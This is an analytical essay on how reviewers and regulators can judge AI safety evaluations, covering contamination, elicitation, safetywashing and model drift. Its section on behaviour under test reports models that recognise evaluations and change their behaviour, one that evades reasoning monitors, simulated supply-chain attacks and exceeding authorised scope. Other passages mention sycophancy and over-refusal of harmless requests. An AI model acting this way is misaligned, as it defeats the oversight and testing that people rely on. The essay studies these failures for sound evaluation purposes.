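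When a model gets the maximum score on a test of dangerous ability, the sensible response is to assume that it has the ability and concentrate on testing its safeguards. OpenAI appears to have done this with the successor models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Their system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), places both models at OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and describes their safeguards as the company's strongest yet.

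A reviewer should be suspicious if a developer cites two near-perfect scores as evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models gives developers a reason to argue this.

A near-perfect score on a test of conduct can hide rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 200 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 15,000 failures in a million similar situations.

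### Contamination

If the test is hard enough, the reviewer should next check whether the model's training data included the questions or close copies of them. The reviewer can start with the dates, because a model cannot have memorised questions written after its training ended. For older public tests, the tester can compare the model's scores on the original and reworded questions. A file that relies on an old public test without reporting this comparison does not show whether the model was trained on the questions.

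Developers sometimes train on benchmark material deliberately. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, in GPT-4's training to improve its reasoning.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share L of the questions has leaked, and that the model gets all of those right. If it would score a on unseen questions, its reported score will be

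L + (1 − L) × a.

If 30% of a test's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, a model that would otherwise score 60% will score 72%. In a test of dangerous ability, the extra 12 points may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. In a test of good conduct with a pass mark of 70%, the model will pass when it should have failed.

The size of the leak can also vary within a test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that hard questions are less likely to leak, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. A reviewer who has the results for each question can therefore look at the hardest ones separately. But a model could do better on the easy questions just because they are easier, so this check cannot replace a comparison with reworded questions.

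Unpublished questions give the best protection. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, Bio-Probe. The company collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test is small, however. If testers marked 21 such answers right or wrong, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 10 points. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it would be a poor basis for a pass mark.

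For tests of conduct, the reviewer should also ask whether the developer trained the model on similar situations. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation that the company built after the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

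That is a large improvement, but how much it means depends on what the model was trained on. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company updated the card six days after publication to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. The update also clarified how its "honeypot" evaluation, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to training and to the incident. Every developer should disclose this information, because a perfect score on familiar scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

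### Elicitation

A model may also score low because the testers didn't try hard enough. The reviewer should ask for evidence that they matched a realistic attacker, as the EU Code requires of its signatories. The file should list the tools, time, further training and number of attempts they gave the model, and show how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they had not found the model's limit.

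The number of attempts can matter a lot. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt per task gives it a score of about 5%. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still know the answer, and an attacker may find a way to get it. OpenAI therefore identifies refusals in its biological tests and counts them as successes, which gives a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, counting refusals as failures gives a score of 40%, while OpenAI's method gives 70%. The true figure probably lies between them, so a reviewer should ask for both. With only the upper figure, a model that started refusing tasks it used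 to fail would appear to have become more capable.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer in tests of conduct as well as in tests of dangerous ability. In a test of conduct, testers attack the model's safeguards, and weak safeguards look strong if the testers don't attack them hard enough.

The best way to separate the two questions is to test the model both with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment in which the biosecurity group received one variant of the model with no biological safeguards, one without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and some with all safeguards. It found no distinct jump in biological ability. But with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Variants with full safeguards refused all of them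 throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark. Because the same benchmark had exposed the fault, new questions would give better evidence that the fix was general. SecureBio delivered its final report about 15 working days after it first received access, compared with the 20 that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations.

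The format of a test also affects the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It also found that results from one format alone don't predict the size of the difference, so a reviewer cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment. Testers have to test the model as an agent if people will use it that way.

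### Behaviour under test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a reviewer has to ask whether it would behave the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other contexts. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the report, adds that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this erodes trust in the validity of some assessments.

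Leading models now commonly show signs of evaluation awareness. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A year later, the research group Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

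These findings do not establish how often awareness changes what a model does. A model may say that it is probably being tested and then act as it would have anyway. But testers can count only the awareness they can detect. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra was often aware without showing it, and concludes that future models in the series will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. The published figures do not prove this, but a reviewer would be prudent to assume it. The GPT-6.2 card also reports that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so a lack of visible signs is less reassuring than it used to be.

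The file should record how the testers looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, how often they found them, and whether the model behaved better in the runs with such signs. If it behaved equally well in the other runs, awareness is a less likely explanation for the result, though this comparison misses any awareness that left no trace. If the model is already on the market, its behaviour in the test can also be compared with records of real use. A low rate of misconduct is weak evidence if the model often recognised the test and nobody made either comparison.

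The sound test in the earlier invented example illustrates how much awareness can matter. Suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and, when it does, passes as often as a safe one. The share of dangerous models that pass rises from 10% to 50%, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 2.7% to 12.2%. A fail is still informative, since a model that fails has a 56% chance of being dangerous.

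The same reasoning applies to the results for GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model carrying out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use. Evaluation awareness does not obviously excuse that result, although a model might take more liberties in an exercise it believes to be harmless. The clean result on OpenAI's own scope test is harder to rely on. In its updated card for the model, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

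### When an imperfect test is still useful

An imperfect result is worth keeping if it still carries some information. Every real test will fall short on at least one of these checks, so a strict reviewer could reject every test. Caban, a severe critic of current practice, argues that faults multiply, so a test of agents that keeps 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its scoring would keep only 42% overall. But he offers this as a rough model, and says explicitly that testing agents is not worthless.

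An imperfect test is useful for a decision only if a pass and a fail would lead to different actions. With the decayed test in the earlier example, the chance that the model was dangerous was 19.1% after a pass and 27.3% after a fail. A regulator who blocks any model with more than a 25% chance of being dangerous would block this one only after a fail. A regulator whose threshold is 5% would block it either way, so the test would not help. The sound test, with chances of 2.7% after a pass and 69.2% after a fail, would be useful to both regulators.

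The threshold should be lower for more severe harms, so passing a mediocre test will rarely justify releasing a model that might help somebody cause a catastrophe. The same test may be adequate for a harm that is minor and easy to reverse.

Weak tests also help a regulator decide which models to examine more closely. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 models and has enough experts to examine 110. A random selection would include about 22 dangerous models, while the 110 that failed the decayed test would include 30. That is a worthwhile gain from a cheap test, provided nobody treats the other 890 models as cleared, since 170 of them are dangerous.

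A flawed test can still give a trustworthy result when the flaw would have pushed the score in the opposite direction. For example, if a model scores high on a test of dangerous ability despite poor elicitation, better elicitation would only raise the score, so the developer has good reason to add safeguards at once. If a model scores low even though many of the answers had leaked, it probably lacks the ability, as long as the testers made a proper effort and the model was not holding back.

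Comparisons between models need more caution. The International AI Safety Report describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores would learn little from those scores about which was safer to use.

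Adding more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. If two tests each pass 90% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent, 50 of the 200 dangerous models and 648 of the 800 safe ones will pass both. The chance that a model is dangerous after two passes is then 7.2%. If the same models pass both tests, the chance stays at 12.2%, the same as after one pass. Dangerous models that recognise one artificial test will probably recognise another like it, so a developer would learn more from monitored real use than from a second benchmark of the same kind.

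## Checking whether a safety score measures safety or general capability

A safety score can mislead a regulator if it rises with general capability, because any stronger model would have looked safer. This can happen even when the developer chooses a relevant benchmark, keeps the questions secret and tests the model thoroughly. Critics call this safetywashing, although they use the word in more than one way.

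### What people mean by safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for people and projects that misleadingly present themselves as making AI safer. One example was a start-up that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

A later post, *beware safety washing*, lists tactics that a company might use, such as publicising a safety team without giving it much power. A reader objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody agrees on the right approach to AI safety, so people could use the term "safety washing" to attack any approach they dislike. The post's author accepted this, but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is as well known as the reader implied.

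Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word a meaning that researchers can test with data. They looked for safety benchmarks on which more capable models score higher. On such a benchmark, a developer can train a larger model, truthfully report a better safety score, and leave readers with a false impression without intending to. (A conference paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the term more broadly, for any systematic overestimation of safety by current evaluations.)

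A reviewer can check for safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense using only the scores of enough models, but showing it in Scholl's sense requires evidence about how a company behaves.

### How to compare safety scores with capability

To get a single measure of general capability, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They did the same for 27 base models, which had not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to put the benchmarks on the same scale.

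The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. The weights make up the first principal component, PC₁, and the capability score of model i is

(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

For chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A reader of the paper's companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why the team had not averaged the benchmarks instead. A co-author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but suspected that an average would lead to similar conclusions.

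Finally, the team adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. This statistic compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores rank them identically, −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

An invented example with five models shows the calculation. Rank 1 is the lowest score, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

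| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 1 | 52% | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1.0 | 2 | 61% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 58% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | 4 | 70% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2.0 | 5 | 77% | 5 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

A regulator may infer that, among these five models, the safety ranking adds little to the capability ranking. Suppose the developer of D releases E and credits safety work for the rise from 70% to 77%. The regulator should ask for more evidence, since a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway. The developer could show how E scored before and after its safety training, or how it compares with rivals of similar capability. If a sixth model had a capability score of 1.0 and a safety score of 85%, something besides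 capability probably helped it, because C and D, the models closest to it in capability, scored only 58% and 70%.

The correlation does not show that the test is worthless or that E is unsafe. It could also be due to chance, because there are only five models. If the safety ranking were random, 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a researcher who tried 24 unrelated benchmarks should expect one such result by luck.

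This problem has already misled researchers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. Across seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at one kind of safety were bad at the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Random draws of seven models from those 18 gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, a quarter of the time.

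### The results from 2024

Ren and colleagues needed to decide what counted as a strong correlation. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure was hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
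|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
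| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. The results were similar when they used training computing power, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models, instead of capability benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, the correlation with computing power was 0.83. The pattern therefore did not depend on their choice of capability benchmarks.

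The table suggests a difference between what a model knows and what it does. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS, but they were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement, because plausible arguments had often led to poor predictions of the correlations. For example, ANLI and jailbreak tests both measure resistance to attack, but scores on ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative one.

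The metric can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always reports the same confidence, the score for whether its answers are right is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, because its higher accuracy reduces the second term. Among chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used a metric based on the first term alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

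They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that do not improve with capability alone. They also recommend that developers claim progress in safety only if they have improved it more than greater capability alone would. They doubt that informal norms would be enough. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions with a clear answer only for contrast with its ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric. Those results had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

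### What later studies found

The 2024 figures describe outdated models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, so they shouldn't be used to judge a benchmark for current models. Later studies support the general concern, but their results are less clear-cut.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour ranked models more like capability benchmarks than like one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models released before and after October 2024. On bias, the results look less reassuring than those of Ren and colleagues, who found low correlations with capability for most of the bias benchmarks they tried. The difference may come from the choice of benchmarks. That choice matters in practice because the only bias result companies report when they release a model is often BBQ accuracy, which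 tracks reasoning.

A safety score can also reflect the format of the test. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of two tests ranking models similarly than sharing a subject, particularly when another language model graded the answers. They also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high refusal score may therefore show only that a model is cautious about everything.

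Wang and colleagues found the same problem in R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the exam benchmark, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge counts as a capability test therefore depends on which metric a developer reports.

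Low capability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, although it wrongly called 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge unsafe. Mistral-Nemo did even worse than Llama on a science exam but got one of the worse AgentHarm scores, so low capability is not the whole explanation.

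*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports early evidence from several other agent benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also reports that agents sometimes recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. A test of whether a model can identify unsafe actions would miss that failure.

### How much a correlation can prove

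Ren and colleagues' method is better suited to choosing what to research than to deciding whether to release a model. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers can reasonably work on something else. But a regulator wants to know whether the model is safe enough, whatever the reason. A medical chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers because it knows more medicine is still safer for patients.

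Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may cause fewer accidents, but argue that overall risk need not fall because people could do more damage by misusing them. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. This is a good reason not to treat one safety score as a measure of all risks, but it doesn't make a test of medical errors invalid.

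The paper also overstates its case when it says that a highly correlated benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Children's height and vocabulary increase together, but a vocabulary test does not measure height. A better check is to remove the part of each score that capability predicts and see whether the remainder predicts anything about safety. Wang and colleagues adjusted scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test for results on two exam benchmarks, and found that the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that AgentHarm measures something about safety that the exam benchmarks do not.

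A low correlation with capability also does not establish a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. A developer who cites a low correlation has ruled out only one fault, that the benchmark mostly measures general capability.

Readers of the companion post raised two further objections. The first was that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so safety could improve alongside capability without capability causing the improvement. The second was that a developer could lower the correlation by including more models that have had special safety training. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlation depends on which models are included and does not establish cause, but defended it as a practical starting point and suggested comparing models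 trained with similar techniques, or even from the same family.

The other objection was that a correlation ignores the size of the differences. If the five models in the example had scored 70.0%, 70.4%, 70.2%, 70.6% and 70.8%, the correlation would still be 0.9, but no developer could advertise much progress. The author who replied conceded that the paper could have explained this better. A reviewer should therefore check how much the score rises with capability, as well as how consistently.

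The companion post applies the critique only to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to diagnostic ones, which show whether a model has reached a threshold of ability. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen should correlate with capability, because it is meant to detect capability. For testing duties, the critique therefore mainly concerns tests in which a high score is supposed to be reassuring.

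### When companies write the tests

A company that knows which scores rise with capability can choose those scores, and it often helps write the tests too. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that build and sell AI also shape the evaluations others use to judge it. The same score may serve as advertising, a governance tool and evidence against regulation.

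They are especially concerned that companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were technical standards. They use "standard" to mean an agreed way of doing something, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised body. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it, but in AI the evaluation often comes first and replaces the agreement. Its makers may be experts in machine learning but have no particular expertise in child safety, elections or whatever else the test is about. Because there is little agreement on which tests are appropriate, companies can choose those that suit them.

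Abdu and Jacobs support this with company statements and government documents. OpenAI, for example, has described itself as leading the way in safety and pointed to its own work on bias and child safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that testing for AI was far less developed than for cars and aeroplanes, and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read these statements as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry expertise at the centre of it.

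That reading is disputable, since Amodei could be right about the state of testing whatever his motives. Abdu and Jacobs do not measure whether companies' tests are more lenient than outsiders' tests, and companies do sometimes publish results that embarrass them. Their essay gives a good reason to check who chose a test and why, but it doesn't show that any company's result is wrong.

They also admit that large firms have influenced standards bodies and promoted complex rules that keep competitors out, so calling an evaluation a standard would solve nothing. They want governments to decide what an AI system should achieve before anyone designs the test, with input from the public and from experts on the relevant harms. To keep the tests from going out of date, officials could agree on the goal publicly and leave the specific test questions to a body that can replace them quickly.

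### From a misleading score to official assurance

Abdu and Jacobs warn that an evaluation can confer legitimacy without closing the original gap in governance. A testing duty can have this effect even if everyone involved is honest, because a score can gain authority at each stage without anyone adding evidence. Suppose a developer picks a recognised truthfulness benchmark, and its new model scores higher than the last one because it is more capable. The developer files the result as evidence of lower risk. An official checks that the file is complete and raises no objection. Customers and journalists then hear that the model has met its legal testing requirements, and may reasonably assume that a public authority found it safe.

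The duty can also encourage companies to choose such scores. Ren and colleagues list public relations as one cause of safetywashing and say companies are especially prone to it under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.

A fixed pass mark could make matters worse. If a regulator required 65% on the safety test in the five-model example, only D and E would pass. If the main danger were misuse by attackers, the regulator would be approving the two most capable models and blocking the three that were probably least useful to an attacker. In the 2024 results, more capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA and also knew more that could help someone make biological weapons, so a pass mark on TruthfulQA would have tended to favour models with more of that knowledge.

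In such a case, an official who is reassured by a pass draws the wrong conclusion, because a pass is evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose again that 20% of 1,000 models are dangerous, but that the capability that makes them dangerous also helps them pass the test, so that 90% of the dangerous models pass and only 60% of the safe ones do. Then 180 dangerous and 480 safe models pass. The chance that a model is dangerous rises from 20% to 27.3% after a pass, and falls to 5.9% after a fail.

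The EU Code of Practice blocks one version of this, because a new model that scores higher on general ability cannot qualify for the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. California's disclosure law has no comparable check. A developer there can publish a higher truthfulness score in its summary of catastrophic risk, and readers have to work out for themselves that greater general ability may have raised both the score and the risk.

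## Checking whether a past result still describes the model in use

An accurate result from a sound test can still mislead a regulator a few months later if people are by then using a different model. Most users reach a model over the internet by sending requests to a name such as "gpt-4.1". The company that runs the service can change the model that answers those requests, so anyone who relies on an old result has to check that it still applies.

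### How a tested model changes

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes version drift, in which the model stays the same but the company changes how it serves it, for example with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

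In product drift, the company replaces or removes the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so developers who kept the old name in their software got answers from the new model. Companies intend some names to switch between models like this. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. Other names, often containing a date, refer to a fixed version, but this protects mainly against product drift. Facchini found that Anthropic's promise of fixed versions was the least restricted among the companies studied, but even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

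### A bias audit repeated after a year

Facchini tested how long an audit result lasts by repeating the same audit three times over 13 months. Facchini prompted each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short start-up pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. There were 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and six universities, three of them elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

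The first round, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, a year later, covered six models, including one from a fifth company, Anthropic. The third followed in October 2026 and used six different pitches. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls.

By the second round, Facchini could repeat the audit on only one of the original four models. The table gives the elite gap, how much more money a model offered founders from elite universities on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

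| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it | Elite gap in 2025 | Elite gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 | €12,966 (same model); €24,987 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
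| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 (Mistral Large 2512) |

The direction of the bias was largely stable. Elite founders got more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In the third round, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of the elite effect was less stable. Facchini measures it mainly with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. For GPT-4.1, d fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, while a preference for founders with French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to about zero. Five weeks after the second round, d for the elite effect was 0.38, almost unchanged.

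Checking only one measure could also give a misleading picture of the newer models. Between Mistral's two models, the gap in euros fell slightly but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because the newer model's offers varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000, down from €106,000). Between DeepSeek's two models, most of the bias shifted from the amount invested to the decision to invest. Among funded founders, the elite gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

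Facchini also compared the notice companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months for generally available models, but gave three months for the two models in the table. OpenAI's policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, though OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Anthropic promises 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks. Google promises nothing for its stable models, although it gave about three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these periods covers a year. The promises also appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

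From this Facchini develops a theory of "evidence anchoring", which holds that how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a bias is common to the class but another company controls the model, the bias persists while the evidence about any one model goes out of date. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes, so an ordinary audit works better in that case.

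### What the audit can and cannot establish

The evidence for version drift is thinner than the study's title suggests, because it rests on one model. Facchini compared nine effects in GPT-4.1 across the year. Together, the effects changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single change, including the drop in the elite preference, remained significant once Facchini treated the 36 names as the units of analysis and corrected for the nine comparisons. The records from 2025 also don't show which model answered. OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1, or replaced the model without saying so.

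The study also does not establish how much a model's results vary between runs when nothing has changed, because Facchini repeated each run only once. Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap grew by about €34,000 in five weeks, which could be drift or ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's d halved over the same period, but it had changed almost as much within a single run.

The evidence for product drift is stronger, since nobody disputes that companies retire models, and the overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new model in all four pairs. But three of those comparisons span a year, so they can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of time passing. Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds can't count as an independent test of it.

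The findings carry over only partly to catastrophic risk. Facchini suggests that the bias persists because companies train their models on similar data, which reflects investors' past preference for elite graduates. Dangerous abilities, however, tend to grow with each generation of models. A test showing that last year's model could not help an amateur make a pathogen is therefore poor evidence about its successor, and relying on it would probably underestimate the risk.

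Version drift matters in a different way for these risks. If a company weakens a safety filter but leaves the weights alone, a test of the model without safeguards remains informative, while a test of how well it refuses harmful requests may not. If the company gives the same model new tools or more computing time per answer, the test without safeguards may also understate what the model can now do. Facchini's study supports the narrower point that any old test result needs evidence connecting it to the model now in use, but it measured none of the effects described here.

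That evidence is mostly missing for safety tests too. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety scores, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had evaluated. However, it reported some results on dangerous abilities as the highest score across several internal versions. One researcher did the study's scoring and another checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, so a regulator that can demand documents could learn more.

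### Fixed intervals and re-test triggers

A fixed interval is the simplest rule for renewal, but it does not account for model changes between tests. If a result counts for 12 months and the company replaces the model after four, the result describes a model no longer in use for the remaining eight. If replacements are equally likely throughout the year, a replacement leaves six months uncovered on average. The four-month interval proposed in Massachusetts would reduce that to two months but require three times as many tests.

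Models do not last long compared with a yearly testing interval. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) report that 22 retired models from three companies had a median time from release to retirement of about 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3. If a company tests a model with that median lifespan on release and again after a year, the model's successor will take over about seven and a half months before the next test is due.

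Replacing a model can change many individual decisions. Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, one of the replacements that Llama's host, Groq, recommends, on 50 cases in which a model had to approve or decline a request. The new model reversed 19 of the 50 decisions (38%), almost always from approval to refusal. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because each model rarely changed its decisions when it repeated the same cases. But the researchers made this comparison after the data had been collected, and the two models ran with different limits on answer length and different reasoning settings. The 38% therefore describes one replacement under particular conditions, and other replacements may change far fewer decisions.

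A re-test trigger solves the timing problem by tying the new test to a change, as the EU's Code does for some events. The difficulty is deciding which changes count. Laws often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change, and Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if a change raised benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly altered what the model refuses, or introduced a new dangerous ability.
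- A drift trigger would require the company to update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts moved beyond a threshold.
- A component trigger would require the company to disclose changes to parts around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters or tools.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, since a company knows when it has changed a filter. The other two need measurements, and Abraham and Bucknall offer thresholds for them only as illustrations. They also warn that companies could keep a model's answers to the reference prompts stable while its answers to other prompts change.

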